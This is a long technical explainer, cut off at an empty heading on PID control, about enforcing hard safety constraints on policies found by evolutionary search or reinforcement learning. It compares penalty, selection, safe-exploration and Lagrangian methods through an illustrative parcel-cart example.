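# Enforcing hard safety constraints on evolved or searched AI policies

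## What makes a constraint hard, and where a policy search can enforce it

A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on observations. It may be a few lines of code, a decision tree or a neural network. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) formally defines a policy as a function from states to probability distributions over actions. Engineers write some policies by hand. In a policy search, a computer generates many candidates, tries them and keeps those that score well. This is useful when good behaviour is easy to score but hard to write down, but it leaves open how to make the resulting policy obey a limit it must never break.

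Consider a motorised cart that carries parcels along a straight track. The track ends two metres to either side of the centre, with a loading station near each end. Fifty times a second the policy reads the cart's position and speed and sets the motor, which can accelerate or brake by at most 2 metres per second per second. Each delivery earns a point, and the cart must never run off the track. The two demands conflict, because a cart that brakes late makes more trips. (The cart and its numbers are an illustration, not an experiment.)

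Evolutionary search makes random changes, called mutations, to a population of candidates, ranks the results by a score, called fitness, and discards the worst. Genetic algorithms do this to lists of parameters, and genetic programming does it to program code. Evolution strategies, which suit neural networks, work a little differently. In the version that *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds on, the algorithm shifts all the network's parameters by a random amount in one direction and then in the opposite one, compares the two scores, and moves the parameters in the direction that scored better. It needs only a single score from each trial run.

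Reinforcement learning uses finer feedback, a reward after every time step. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of these rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. It explores mostly by trying different actions, whereas an evolution strategy tries different parameters. In their basic forms, both methods treat the end of the track only as something that affects the score. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) describes standard reinforcement learning as offering no guarantee that safety constraints hold during training or after deployment.

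A hard constraint is a condition that no accepted policy may break, however much reward it would gain by doing so. A soft constraint lowers a policy's score when the policy breaks it, so enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose the engineers subtract 100 points whenever the cart leaves the track. A candidate that brakes late might earn five extra points per episode (one trial run from start to finish) and leave the track once in fifty episodes. The penalty lowers its score by an average of two points per episode, so it still comes out three points ahead and the search keeps it.

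*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power system. It accepts soft constraints for preferences, for exploration in simulation, and for violations from which the system recovers, such as a slight overshoot in speed. Hard constraints require an accurate model and a tolerance for overcautious behaviour. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the main advantage of soft methods is that the agent learns about danger from experience, without an explicit model of itself or its surroundings.

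### Three meanings of "safe"

In the strictest sense, a policy is "safe" if no violation occurs in any state that can be reached from a permitted start under permitted disturbances. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank this as the highest of three levels of safety and write it as c(x, u, w) ≤ 0 at every time step, where x is the state, u the action and w the disturbance. For the cart, c is the distance from the centre minus two metres.

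This sense is hard to attain. Curcio and colleagues point out that for general nonlinear systems with continuous uncertainty, even whether a satisfactory policy exists is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle it in every case. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) adds that the probability of violation can rarely be reduced to zero when the dynamics are stochastic. If gusts of any strength can hit the cart, no policy can keep it on the track against all of them. A worst-case claim therefore needs a bound on the disturbances, and it holds only while they stay within that bound.

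In a weaker sense, a constraint is hard if the policy violates it in at most a share ε of scenarios, where a scenario is one starting state and the disturbances that follow. An ε of 1% still allows violations in 10,000 of a million scenarios. Curcio and colleagues aim for this weaker guarantee and attach a confidence level, 1 − δ, because they judge the share from a random sample.

It also matters whether the probability covers the whole episode or one time step. Under the probabilistic constraint that Mestres and colleagues use, an episode is bad if the state ever leaves the safe set. Brunke and colleagues' formula for their middle level bounds the probability at each step separately, which can be far looser. If the cart's episodes lasted 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, and each step had an independent 0.1% chance of violation, about 63% of episodes would contain at least one violation.

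The loosest sense is also among the most popular in reinforcement learning. The designer assigns a cost to each time step, say 1 when the cart is off the track and 0 otherwise, and requires the expected total per episode to stay within a limit. Suppose the limit is 25, and in 96 of a hundred episodes the cart never leaves the track, but in each of the other four it runs off and stays off for 625 steps (12.5 seconds). The average cost is 4 × 625 / 100 = 25, so the policy meets the limit. A policy under which the cart spends 25 steps off the track in every episode also meets it. Neither policy would be acceptable to a designer who required that the cart never leave the track.

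*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its constraint limits only the expected accumulated cost, so a particular run may exceed the limit. Its experiments can only estimate that expectation from a finite number of runs. Its safety theorem holds "with probability at least 1 − 2δ", but that probability is over the randomness of the learning process, and the guarantee still covers only the expected cost. Readers therefore need to check what the probability in a high-probability guarantee applies to.

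*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of the difference between a hard limit and an average budget. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. Under a hard limit of five units, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Under an average budget of c units, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time, and the damage per episode was highly variable. With c = 5, this second policy also does five units of damage on average, but it goes left with probability 5/6, so its chance of doing six or more units in an episode is (5/6)⁶, or about one in three (calculated here from the paper's formula).

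The probability that the cart leaves the track during an episode is at most the expected number of steps it spends off the track. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate constraints on the average to constraints on the share of bad episodes. With a budget of 0.01 steps, at most 1% of episodes can be bad. A budget of 25 steps sets no limit on that share, since a probability cannot exceed one. Only a budget of zero rules out violations, except those with probability zero.

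### Safety of the result and safety of the search

A search may cause many failures before it finds a safe policy. Curcio and colleagues distinguish safe deployment, which concerns the finished policy, from safe exploration, which concerns failures while the algorithm is still learning. Failures in a simulator waste only computing time, but on real equipment each bad candidate can do damage. A search with 200 candidates per generation and 100 generations makes 20,000 trial runs, so if one in a thousand sends the cart off the track, the cart will crash twenty times before the search ends.

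As Lehman (2019) explains in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, evolution poses a particular difficulty because an arbitrary mutation of a perfectly safe controller may be unsafe. A penalty does not prevent the first accident, because the search has to incur the penalty before it can learn to avoid it. Lehman is most concerned about embodied evolution, in which the whole search runs on physical robots, and about the common practice of evolving a robot's policy in simulation and then fine-tuning it on the real one.

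Reinforcement learning has the same split. A 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues records whether each algorithm's safety guarantee covers training, the period after convergence, or both. Among the algorithms that learn by acting under an average-cost budget, only DOPE had a guarantee for both. Guarantees during training were much more common where the constraint applied at every step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives planetary exploration and healthcare as examples of applications that need such constraints from the start of learning.

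### Six places in the search loop

Designers first fix the form of the policy, such as a network with a certain number of layers. The search then runs in a loop. Mutation, or a learning update in reinforcement learning, produces new candidates. An evaluator, meaning the tests, the simulator and the scoring code, runs and scores each candidate, and a selection rule determines which ones seed the next round. When the loop stops, someone tests the winner and deploys it, perhaps behind a runtime filter, a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces unsafe actions as the policy chooses them.

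A constraint can enter at any of these points. In *Methods to evolve legal phenotypes*, Yu and Bentley (1998) identified eleven ways to handle constraints at various stages of an evolutionary algorithm, and tried five of them on a genetic programming system with a constraint on run-time errors. For policies, there are six places where a constraint can enter.

| Place | What it could guarantee | What it assumes |
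|---|---|---|
| Form of the policy | No parameter setting open to the search breaks the constraint. | Designers can turn the limit into a property of the policy's structure, and know enough about how actions move the system. |
| Mutation operators | Every offspring of a feasible parent is feasible. | The first parents are feasible, and a rule exists for telling which changes keep them so. |
| Score | A violation lowers a candidate's rank. | The penalty outweighs what the violation earns, and the test scenarios include the dangerous ones. |
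| Selection rule | No candidate with a recorded violation survives. | The evaluator records every violation that matters. |
| Runtime filter | No unsafe action reaches the motor, whichever policy proposes it. | The filter's model and sensors are right, and a safe action still exists when it intervenes. |
| Acceptance test | The released policy carries a proof or a statistical certificate. | The model or the sampled scenarios match real use, and nobody alters the policy afterwards. |

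The form of the policy, the mutation operators and the runtime filter take effect before a candidate moves the cart, so they can protect equipment during the search. A score or a selection rule takes effect only after the candidate has run. An acceptance test can take effect before any trial run if it uses a proof from a model, but a statistical certificate requires many runs.

The score and the selection rule are the easiest places to put a constraint, but they act only on what the evaluator recorded. If a candidate stayed on the track in all twenty test scenarios, they treat it the same as one that will never leave the track. The main question about any such design is whether a limit that exists only there still holds under mutation, exploration and learned shortcuts. One discouraging result comes from Curcio and colleagues, who tested 25 ready-made policies for four simulated legged robots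 from a public collection, RL Baselines3 Zoo. The reward in these tasks includes a bonus for remaining in a "healthy" state, which is effectively a soft safety constraint. Nineteen of the 25 policies failed a statistical check for safety violations with ε and δ both set at 1%.

A constraint enforced outside the score can also fail, for example when a filter checks only the cart's present position. Suppose the cart is 1.5 metres from the centre and moving outwards at 2 metres per second. It is still on the track, but at full braking it needs v²/2a = 4/4 = 1 metre to stop, and it has only half a metre left. The filter will let the cart reach this state and then find no safe action. It has to intervene earlier, while the cart's distance from the centre plus its braking distance is still less than two metres.

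*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) describes the general problem using a constraint's relative degree, the number of times one has to differentiate the constrained quantity before the action appears in the formula. A position limit has relative degree one if the policy sets the speed and two if it sets the acceleration, as with the cart. The paper's method, which builds the constraint into the form of the policy, covers only relative degree one, so it doesn't cover the cart's position limit as it stands. The method also assumes a deterministic environment, a linear limit and training that converges.

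A designer can enforce a constraint in more than one place. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* recommends soft penalties during training, where they help the search learn quickly, and a hard filter when the policy runs.

### Writing the constraint so that a program can check it

To be checkable, the constraint "the cart must never leave the track" must be stated with a predicate, a time horizon, a range of scenarios and a model of the world. One version follows, where p is position, v is velocity, u is the motor's acceleration and w is the disturbance, all in metres and seconds.

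For every start with |p(0)| ≤ 1 and |v(0)| ≤ 0.5, and every run of disturbances with |w(t)| ≤ 0.3, the condition |p(t)| ≤ 2 holds at each step t from 0 to 1,000, where

p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.02 · v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.02 · (u(t) + w(t)), with |u(t)| ≤ 2.

The predicate is the yes-or-no test, here |p(t)| ≤ 2. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint explicit if it has a formula that a program can evaluate, and implicit if the system is too complex for one and a model must be trained to recognise violations. The track limit is explicit, while "Do not alarm people standing beside the track" is implicit. A guarantee about an implicit constraint can be no better than the trained model.

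A check that adds up violations over an episode has to count safe steps as zero. Curcio and colleagues sum max{0, c} over the steps and require the total to be exactly zero. Without the max, each step in the middle of the track would add −2 to the total and offset a later step beyond the track's end.

Some hard limits apply to a running total, such as the charge in a battery. The current position and speed then don't give a policy enough information to choose its actions. In the left-or-right example of Castellano and colleagues, a policy without memory can respect a hard limit on damage only by never going left. They add the remaining budget to the state that the policy observes, so that the limit on the total can be checked at each step.

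The time horizon matters because a policy can pass a short test and still violate the constraint later. Suppose the cart waits at the centre for its next parcel and drifts outwards by a millimetre per second. It passes any 20-second test but leaves the track after 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Safety over 1,000 steps implies safety over a longer shift only if every episode ends in a state where the next is permitted to start, or if a separate argument shows that the cart can never leave some safe set of states.

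A worst-case safety claim needs only the bounds on starts and disturbances, while a claim about a share ε or an average also depends on how often each scenario occurs. For example, if the tests rarely start the cart near the end of the track but the night shift always parks it there, the true share of violations may be many times the certified one.

The model is the part that engineers can least often take for granted. Brunke and colleagues split the dynamics into a known part and an unknown part to be learned from data, and they assume throughout that the robot's state can be measured directly rather than estimated. For the cart, this means that p(t) is the true position. If the sensor counts wheel turns and the wheels slip, the reading can satisfy the predicate while the cart goes over the edge. Lehman warns that simulators may likewise leave out the rare, safety-critical cases that a policy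 later encounters in use. The two equations above leave out wheel slip, so neither a proof nor a million simulated episodes based on them would cover that accident.

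## Putting the constraint in the fitness score or the selection rule

Most methods for handling constraints in evolutionary search come from engineering design, where a candidate is a set of dimensions for a beam or a pressure vessel. Coello Coello (2002) surveys these methods in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* and notes that evolutionary algorithms are unconstrained optimisers. The designer therefore has to add the constraint, usually through the fitness score or the rule that picks the survivors.

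In the formulas below, f is a candidate's reward, where higher is better, and V is its recorded violation, which is zero if the evaluator detected none. For the cart, V could be the total distance in metres by which it overshot the end of the track across the test episodes. Most of the original papers minimise their objective, so their signs differ.

### Penalties

A static penalty subtracts a fixed multiple of the violation from the reward:

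F = f − R · V

The penalty factor R is the same in every generation. V can count the constraints a candidate breaks or measure how far it is from satisfying them. Coello Coello reports Richardson and colleagues' guidance that distance works better, and that a count alone is unlikely to lead to any solution when there are few constraints and few feasible candidates. A count gives the same penalty to a cart that overshoots by a centimetre and one that overshoots by a metre, so selection cannot favour the smaller overshoot.

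A good value for the penalty factor R is hard to find. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, showed this on a welded-beam design problem with four dimensions and five constraints, running a genetic algorithm 50 times for each of several values of R. With R = 1, thirteen runs never found a feasible beam in about 40,000 evaluations, and only three came within 10% of the best-known cost. With much larger values, every run found a feasible beam, but in most runs the final cost was more than 50% away from the best known. The first feasible beam to appear scored so far above the rest that the population soon converged near it.

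Coello Coello explains that the penalty should ideally be just high enough to keep infeasible candidates from scoring best. That level is hard to find when the boundary of the feasible region is unknown, as it often is when a simulator determines what is feasible.

Many penalty functions square the violation, which is risky for a hard constraint. Suppose each extra metre that the cart travels outwards earns 5 points, and the cart overshoots the end by g metres. The overshoot then changes the score by 5g − Rg², which is highest at g = 5/(2R). With R = 25 the best-scoring policy runs 10 centimetres past the end of the track, and with R = 250 it runs 1 centimetre past. No finite R brings the overshoot to zero. If the penalty is Rg without the square, any R above 5 is enough. (These numbers are an illustration.)

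Some methods change R during the search. Joines and Houck's dynamic penalty sets R to (0.5t)^α in generation t, with α equal to 1 or 2, so that the search can cross infeasible regions early but has to leave them later. Coello Coello reports that in other researchers' tests, this method usually converged either to an infeasible solution or to a feasible one far from the optimum.

An adaptive penalty changes in response to the results so far. In Bean and Hadj-Alouane's version, the algorithm checks the best candidate from each of the last k generations. If all of them were feasible, it lowers the penalty weight R by dividing it by a constant. If none were, it raises R by multiplying it by a somewhat smaller constant. Otherwise it leaves R alone. This keeps the search close to the boundary of the feasible region, where the optimum often lies. But if the tests miss rare violations, the best candidates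 can look feasible when they aren't, and the algorithm then lowers R when it shouldn't.

The augmented Lagrangian combines a penalty with a multiplier λ that the algorithm learns as it goes. Here g is the amount by which a candidate exceeds the limit, and it is negative if the candidate has room to spare:

F = f − [max(0, λ + ρg)² − λ²] / (2ρ)

After each round of search, the algorithm replaces λ with max(0, λ + ρg), using the g of the best candidate. In the example with 5 points per metre, if ρ = 50 and λ starts at 0, the first round ends with an overshoot of 10 centimetres, as under the squared penalty with R = 25. The multiplier rises to 5, and in the second round the best score is at g = 0. The method can therefore reach the limit without an ever larger penalty factor, but it leaves no margin, so the smallest disturbance that the tests left out will carry the cart over the edge. A designer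 who wants a margin has to write it into g. Reinforcement learning uses similar multiplier updates, which the next section covers.

### Rejection and ranking rules

The simplest selection rule discards every infeasible candidate. *Constraint Satisfaction Methods* (Tauritz, 2024) describes a version that generates replacements until one is feasible. If one candidate in a thousand is feasible, filling a population of 100 takes about 100,000 attempts. This may be acceptable if a quick formula can check each attempt. *The COMOGA Method* (Surry and Radcliffe, 1997) considers rejection impractical when checking a constraint takes as much computation as evaluating the candidate. This is usually the case for policies, since the evaluator has to run the cart to find out whether it stays on the track.

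Another version gives every infeasible candidate a fitness of zero. If the whole first generation is infeasible, all candidates score the same and, as Coello Coello notes, the search stagnates. Rejection also makes it hard to move between separate feasible regions, because a lineage cannot cross the infeasible gap in small steps. A single mutation has to jump it, and the designer rarely knows how wide it is.

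Deb avoids the penalty factor by comparing candidates in pairs:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the higher reward wins.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

The rules never weigh reward against violation, so they have no weight to tune. They need a population and a selection step that compares candidates. Infeasible candidates can still become parents. If 30% of the population is infeasible and selection draws random pairs, about 9% of the pairs contain two infeasible candidates, and one of the two becomes a parent.

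With these rules and some further changes, all 50 of Deb's runs on the welded beam came within about 0.1% of the best-known cost. The rules don't explain all of the improvement, because the successful runs also encoded the beam's dimensions as real numbers, while the penalty runs had used binary. When Deb applied the new rules to binary encodings, no run came within 50% of the best-known cost, which is worse than the penalty did with R = 1.

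Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, argue that always ranking feasible candidates first is too strict, because infeasible ones can help the search move between separate feasible regions. Their algorithm starts from a random order and sweeps through the population repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until a complete sweep produces no swap. It compares two feasible neighbours by reward. If at least one is infeasible, it compares them by reward with probability P and by violation otherwise.

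The tests covered 13 benchmark problems with 30 runs each. With P = 0, which ranks every feasible candidate above every infeasible one, results were worse on six problems than with P = 0.45 and about the same on the rest. Raising P slightly, to 0.475, improved most results further, but on one problem only 6 of the 30 runs found any feasible solution. At P = 0.45, a policy with a recorded violation and a higher reward has a 45% chance of ranking above a safe neighbour in any one comparison.

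The epsilon-constrained method temporarily tolerates small violations. If both candidates have V ≤ ε, or if their violations are equal, the one with the higher reward wins. Otherwise, the one with the smaller violation wins. With ε = 0, this matches Deb's rules. A typical run starts with a large ε and shrinks it to zero well before the end. Takahama and Sakai (2008), in *Constrained Optimization by ε Constrained Differential Evolution with Dynamic ε-Level Control*, apply the method to differential evolution, which mutates candidates by adding differences between other candidates. Problems with a very small feasible region are especially difficult, and they note that designers often handle these with a fixed schedule for the allowable violation.

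A designer can also keep two populations, ranking feasible candidates by reward and infeasible ones by how much they violate the constraints. Each offspring joins the population that matches its own test result, so useful traits can pass between the two. Coello Coello describes a closely related method, the segregated genetic algorithm of Le Riche and colleagues, which ranks all candidates once under a heavy penalty and once under a moderate one, then takes parents from the top of both lists.

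Surry and Radcliffe get a similar effect within one population. For each selection decision, their algorithm randomly picks either constraint violation or objective value as the criterion, and it adjusts the odds to keep a fixed share of the population feasible. On a set of test problems from earlier work, it was the only evolutionary method known to them that found feasible solutions in every run.

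| Method | When designers choose it | What happens while no candidate is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Static penalty | They can estimate how much reward a violation earns. | Selection trades reward against violation, and may settle on an infeasible candidate if R is too small. |
| Dynamic or adaptive penalty | No single value of R suits the whole search. | R rises, either on schedule or after k infeasible generations. |
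| Augmented Lagrangian | The violation varies smoothly and the best candidate will touch the limit. | The multiplier rises from round to round. |
| Rejection | Feasible candidates are common and cheap to recognise. | The search stalls or keeps generating replacements. |
| Deb's rules | They have no basis for choosing R. | Selection ignores reward and favours smaller violations. |
| Stochastic ranking | The feasible region may consist of separate parts. | Some comparisons still go by reward, so the search can drift away from the limit. |
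| Epsilon-constrained method | The feasible region is very small. | Candidates within ε compete on reward, and the others on violation. |
| Two populations | Infeasible candidates may carry useful traits. | The feasible population stays empty while the other one moves towards the limit. |

For a hard constraint, all of these methods need a final step that returns only a candidate with no recorded violation. The final population may contain no such candidate, and it may also contain candidates whose violations the evaluator missed.

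### Two policies and twenty test episodes

The evaluator can calculate a welded beam's constraint violation exactly from a formula, but it has to estimate the violation of a policy operating under random disturbances from a sample of episodes, which may contain no violations.

Suppose policy A earns 100 points per episode and never violates the constraint, while policy B earns 130 points and violates it in 2% of episodes. A penalty of k points per violation lowers B's average score by 0.02k points per episode. A scores higher only if 130 − 0.02k < 100, so k must exceed 1,500. In general, the penalty must exceed the extra reward divided by the probability of violation. If B violated the constraint once in 10,000 episodes, the threshold would be 300,000.

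Those thresholds apply to long-run averages. If the evaluator runs only 20 episodes, B completes them all without a violation with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. In that case, B scores 130 against A's 100, whatever the value of k. Rejecting policies that violate the constraint doesn't help either, because B has no recorded violation. Deb's rules also select B, because both policies appear feasible and B has the higher reward.

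A population makes this worse. If it contains ten policies like B and the evaluator tests each on its own random episodes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.98²⁰)¹⁰, or more than 99.99%. Any that passes will beat the safe policies on reward, so the winner is almost certain to be unsafe even if the other 90 candidates are all like A. When breaking the constraint raises reward, choosing the highest scorer among the policies that passed favors unsafe policies that were lucky in their tests.

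Rarer violations are even harder to catch. A policy that violates the constraint once in a thousand episodes has a 98% chance of completing 20 episodes without a violation. Selection can therefore remove frequent violators quickly but leave occasional ones, making a population with a clean record look safer than it is.

Retesting helps if the episodes are new. If B has to survive 20 fresh episodes in each of ten generations, its chance of a clean record falls to 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Rerunning the same 20 scenarios adds nothing if the simulation is deterministic, and neither does carrying over the score from an earlier generation. B's offspring are also a problem, because they may inherit the late braking that makes B both profitable and dangerous, but each starts with no recorded violations. The section on certifying neural policies gives the number of tests that a given violation rate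 requires. Both calculations assume that a policy behaves the same under test as in use, which the section on passing the evaluation examines.

### Offspring are untested until they run

Mutation can turn a safe parent into an unsafe offspring, so many unsafe trials occur even if the evaluator detects every unsafe offspring and the selection rule discards it immediately. If each generation has 100 offspring and 10% of them are unsafe, a search of 200 generations runs 2,000 unsafe trials, which means up to 2,000 crashes on a physical cart.

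The share of unsafe trials may not fall as the search improves. If a cart that brakes late gets more reward, the best parents end up close to the limit. Suppose a parent turns round 1 centimetre before the end of the track, and mutation shifts its turning point by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. About 46% of its offspring will run off the end. For a parent that turns round 20 centimetres before the end, the share is about 2%. The designer can reduce unsafe trials with smaller mutations or a margin inside the limit, but this slows the search or lowers the reward.

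The evolution strategy that Curcio and colleagues build on can return a network that it has never tested. Each update produces a new network, different from the two shifted copies that the algorithm has just tried. If the search stops right after an update, someone has to test the final network before making any claims about it.

### Can evolutionary search avoid unsafe trials?

*Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) compares several ways of limiting unsafe evaluations in problems where a violation causes an irreversible loss, such as a broken machine or an injured patient. The search has a safety budget, which is the number of unsafe evaluations it may make and can be zero. The search stops as soon as it exceeds this budget. One example is a study that looked for electrical stimulation settings to treat rats with spinal cord injuries, where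 a bad setting could set back a rat's recovery.

One evolutionary method in the comparison was violation avoidance, which Kaji and colleagues proposed in 2009. Before running a new offspring, the algorithm finds the most similar candidate it has already evaluated. If that candidate was unsafe, the algorithm discards the offspring and generates another. Because this happens before the trial, the algorithm has to guess whether the offspring is safe. The comparison also included an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that ignores the safety constraint.

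The competing methods used Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that takes the results so far and predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every untried point. The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts from at least one point known to be safe and expands a safe set step by step. In the benchmark, the lower confidence bound at a point was l = μ − 2σ. SafeOpt adds a new point x to the safe set if, for some point s already in the set,

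l(s) − L · d(s, x) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two points, h is the safety threshold and L is the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply the measured quantity can change. Suppose the engineers are tuning one braking parameter of the cart, the measured quantity is the distance left to the end of the track, and h is zero. If the lower bound at the current setting is 0.3 metres, and the distance can shrink by at most 2 metres per unit of the parameter, every setting within 0.15 units is safe to try.

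SafeOpt then tries the point with the most uncertain prediction among the safe points that might give the best result or enlarge the safe set. A variant, Safe-UCB, tries the safe point with the highest upper confidence bound. Kim and colleagues also tested modified versions of both, which drop the Lipschitz condition and accept any point whose own lower bound is at least h. These versions are easier to use because they don't require knowing L, but they are riskier.

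The benchmark used two mathematical functions of two variables. The same noisy measurement served as both objective and safety check, and a trial was unsafe if the measured value was below the threshold h. The sphere function has a single peak, and its threshold made 95% of the search space unsafe. The Styblinski–Tang function has four peaks of different heights, and Kim and colleagues tested it with thresholds that made 65% or 75% of the space unsafe. At 65%, a safe region connects three of the peaks, including the highest, but at 75%, unsafe regions surround each peak. Every method started from 2 or 10 known safe points and had 100 evaluations, and they ran each method 20 times.

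On the sphere function, violation avoidance performed about as well as the algorithm that ignored safety. Across the experiments, it never made more unsafe evaluations than that algorithm and usually made slightly fewer. With more starting points, unsafe evaluations increased for both evolutionary methods, whose populations grew with the number of starting points and explored more widely. They decreased for the Gaussian-process methods, except Safe-UCB, because the model had more data.

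Tests on the four-peaked function showed the opposite weakness. When the starting points lay around two of the lower peaks, both evolutionary methods could reach the highest peak, even across unsafe regions, but they made unsafe evaluations in doing so. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB hardly improved on their starting points. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the Lipschitz constant, which they had calculated over the whole search space. The function is much steeper at the edges than in the safe regions, so the rule excluded almost every step. Modified SafeOpt made no unsafe evaluations but settled on a nearby peak. Modified Safe-UCB found the highest peak when a safe path led to it, but made many unsafe evaluations on the way.

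A zero safety budget changed the ranking. On the sphere function, only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB still converged efficiently to the optimum. On the four-peaked function, violation avoidance did very poorly because an early unsafe trial ended the run, while the modified Gaussian-process methods did best. Kim and colleagues conclude that evolutionary algorithms are not safe optimisers in general, though they see potential in combining them with a check before each trial. Given their zero-budget results, a nearest-neighbour check seems too weak for a constraint that the search may never break.

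The Gaussian-process methods also depend on assumptions. Kim and colleagues calculated L from the true function, which is impossible in a real application. They warn that setting L too low can cause more violations and setting it too high can leave the search stuck. The fixed factor of 2 in the confidence bound limits the chance of failure at each step, but not over the whole search. If the model is right, the true value of a point on the edge of the modified methods' safe set has about a 2.3% chance of being below the threshold, and a search may try many such points.

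Scale is the greater obstacle for policies. These methods typically work on a grid of possible settings, and the benchmark's grid had 500 × 500 points for two variables. Ten parameters with 50 values each would need about 10¹⁷ points, and a neural network has far more than ten parameters. SafeOpt therefore suits controllers with a few parameters, and researchers have used methods of this kind to tune quadrotors.

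Violation avoidance also depends on what the evaluator measures. In the benchmark, every trial returned a number showing how close the point was to the threshold. An evaluator that records only whether the cart left the track would usually record no violation after one episode with policy B, and violation avoidance would then treat policies similar to B as safe. Also recording how much track was left can reveal a near miss before the first crash.

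## Putting the constraint in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gets feedback after every time step, so a designer can add a second signal, a cost, alongside the reward. The usual framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, a distribution of starting states and, for each state and action, the probabilities of what happens next. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the constrained version by adding one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the task is to find the policy π that solves

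maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(t)], subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(t)] ≤ d

Here r(t) and c(t) are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over episodes, and d is the limit. The discount factor γ, just below 1, makes later steps count for less.

The limit d applies to an average, so it allows rare but severe violations. Discounting weakens it further. If γ is 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, as much as one at the start. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) avoids the discounting by limiting the undiscounted total for each episode.

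A designer can bring the budget closer to a hard constraint by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation and then ending the episode. The average undiscounted cost per episode then equals the share of episodes with a violation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) describes benchmark tasks in which a violation either adds a cost or ends the episode.

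### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve the problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ, which must be at least zero:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

If a policy is over budget, raising λ always lowers L, so L has no minimum over the permitted λ. If the policy is within budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward J(π). The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the one with the highest reward within budget.

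The algorithm looks for that policy in rounds. It runs some episodes with the current policy, estimates the cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + K · (J_C − d))

It then adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises J − λJ_C. As in the augmented Lagrangian, the multiplier is a learned penalty factor. Fixed factors are hard to choose in reinforcement learning too. One of Achiam and colleagues' tasks rewards a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but requires it to stay inside a narrower safe zone. With a fixed factor of 1, the robot violated the constraint by a wide margin, and with a factor of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

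The learned multiplier reacts late. Suppose the cost is the number of steps per episode that the cart spends off the track, and the budget is 25. Braking later earns 2 points for every extra step off the track, so λ has to reach 2 before the reward stops pushing the cost up. In each round the policy update changes the cost by 5 × (2 − λ), and K is 0.04. Training starts with a cost of zero and λ at zero. The table shows what happens from round 3 on, first with this update and then with a modified one that the next subsection explains. (The numbers are an illustration.)

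| Round | Cost, plain update | λ, plain update | Cost, modified update | λ, modified update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.0 | 0.00 | 20.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 0.20 | 30.0 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 39.0 | 0.76 | 36.5 | 1.81 |
| 6 | 45.2 | 1.57 | 37.5 | 2.40 |
| 7 | 47.4 | 2.46 | 35.4 | 2.62 |
| 8 | 45.0 | 3.26 | 32.3 | 2.60 |
| 9 | 38.7 | 3.81 | 29.3 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 29.7 | 4.00 | 27.0 | 2.32 |
| 11 | 19.7 | 3.79 | 25.4 | 2.17 |

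With the plain update, the cost crosses the budget in round 4, but λ is then only 0.2, so the cost keeps rising to almost twice the budget. By the time the cost is back near 25, λ has grown to 4 and pushes the cost far below that. The multiplier then shrinks, and in round 18 the cost is back above 30. In this example the cycle never ends, and half of all rounds are over budget. If the reward for late braking levelled off, the swings would shrink over time.

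Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the environments they tried in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. Proofs that the Lagrangian method converges have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that the policy may therefore violate the constraint for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

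Starting with a large multiplier doesn't solve the problem. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 on two simple tasks, the policy kept to the limit but earned substantially less reward. They add that the multiplier can fall while the policy is harmless and then be too small when the policy learns something new. In one of their runs, the four-legged robot roughly kept to the limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350, and then abruptly exceeded it.

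Setting the budget d to zero doesn't make the constraint hard either. The average cost can't be negative, so the plain update can only raise λ or leave it unchanged. Every accidental violation in training permanently raises the penalty, even if the policy is already overcautious. And once violations are so rare that a batch of episodes contains none, the estimated cost is zero and the algorithm learns nothing more about them.

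### PID control of the multiplier

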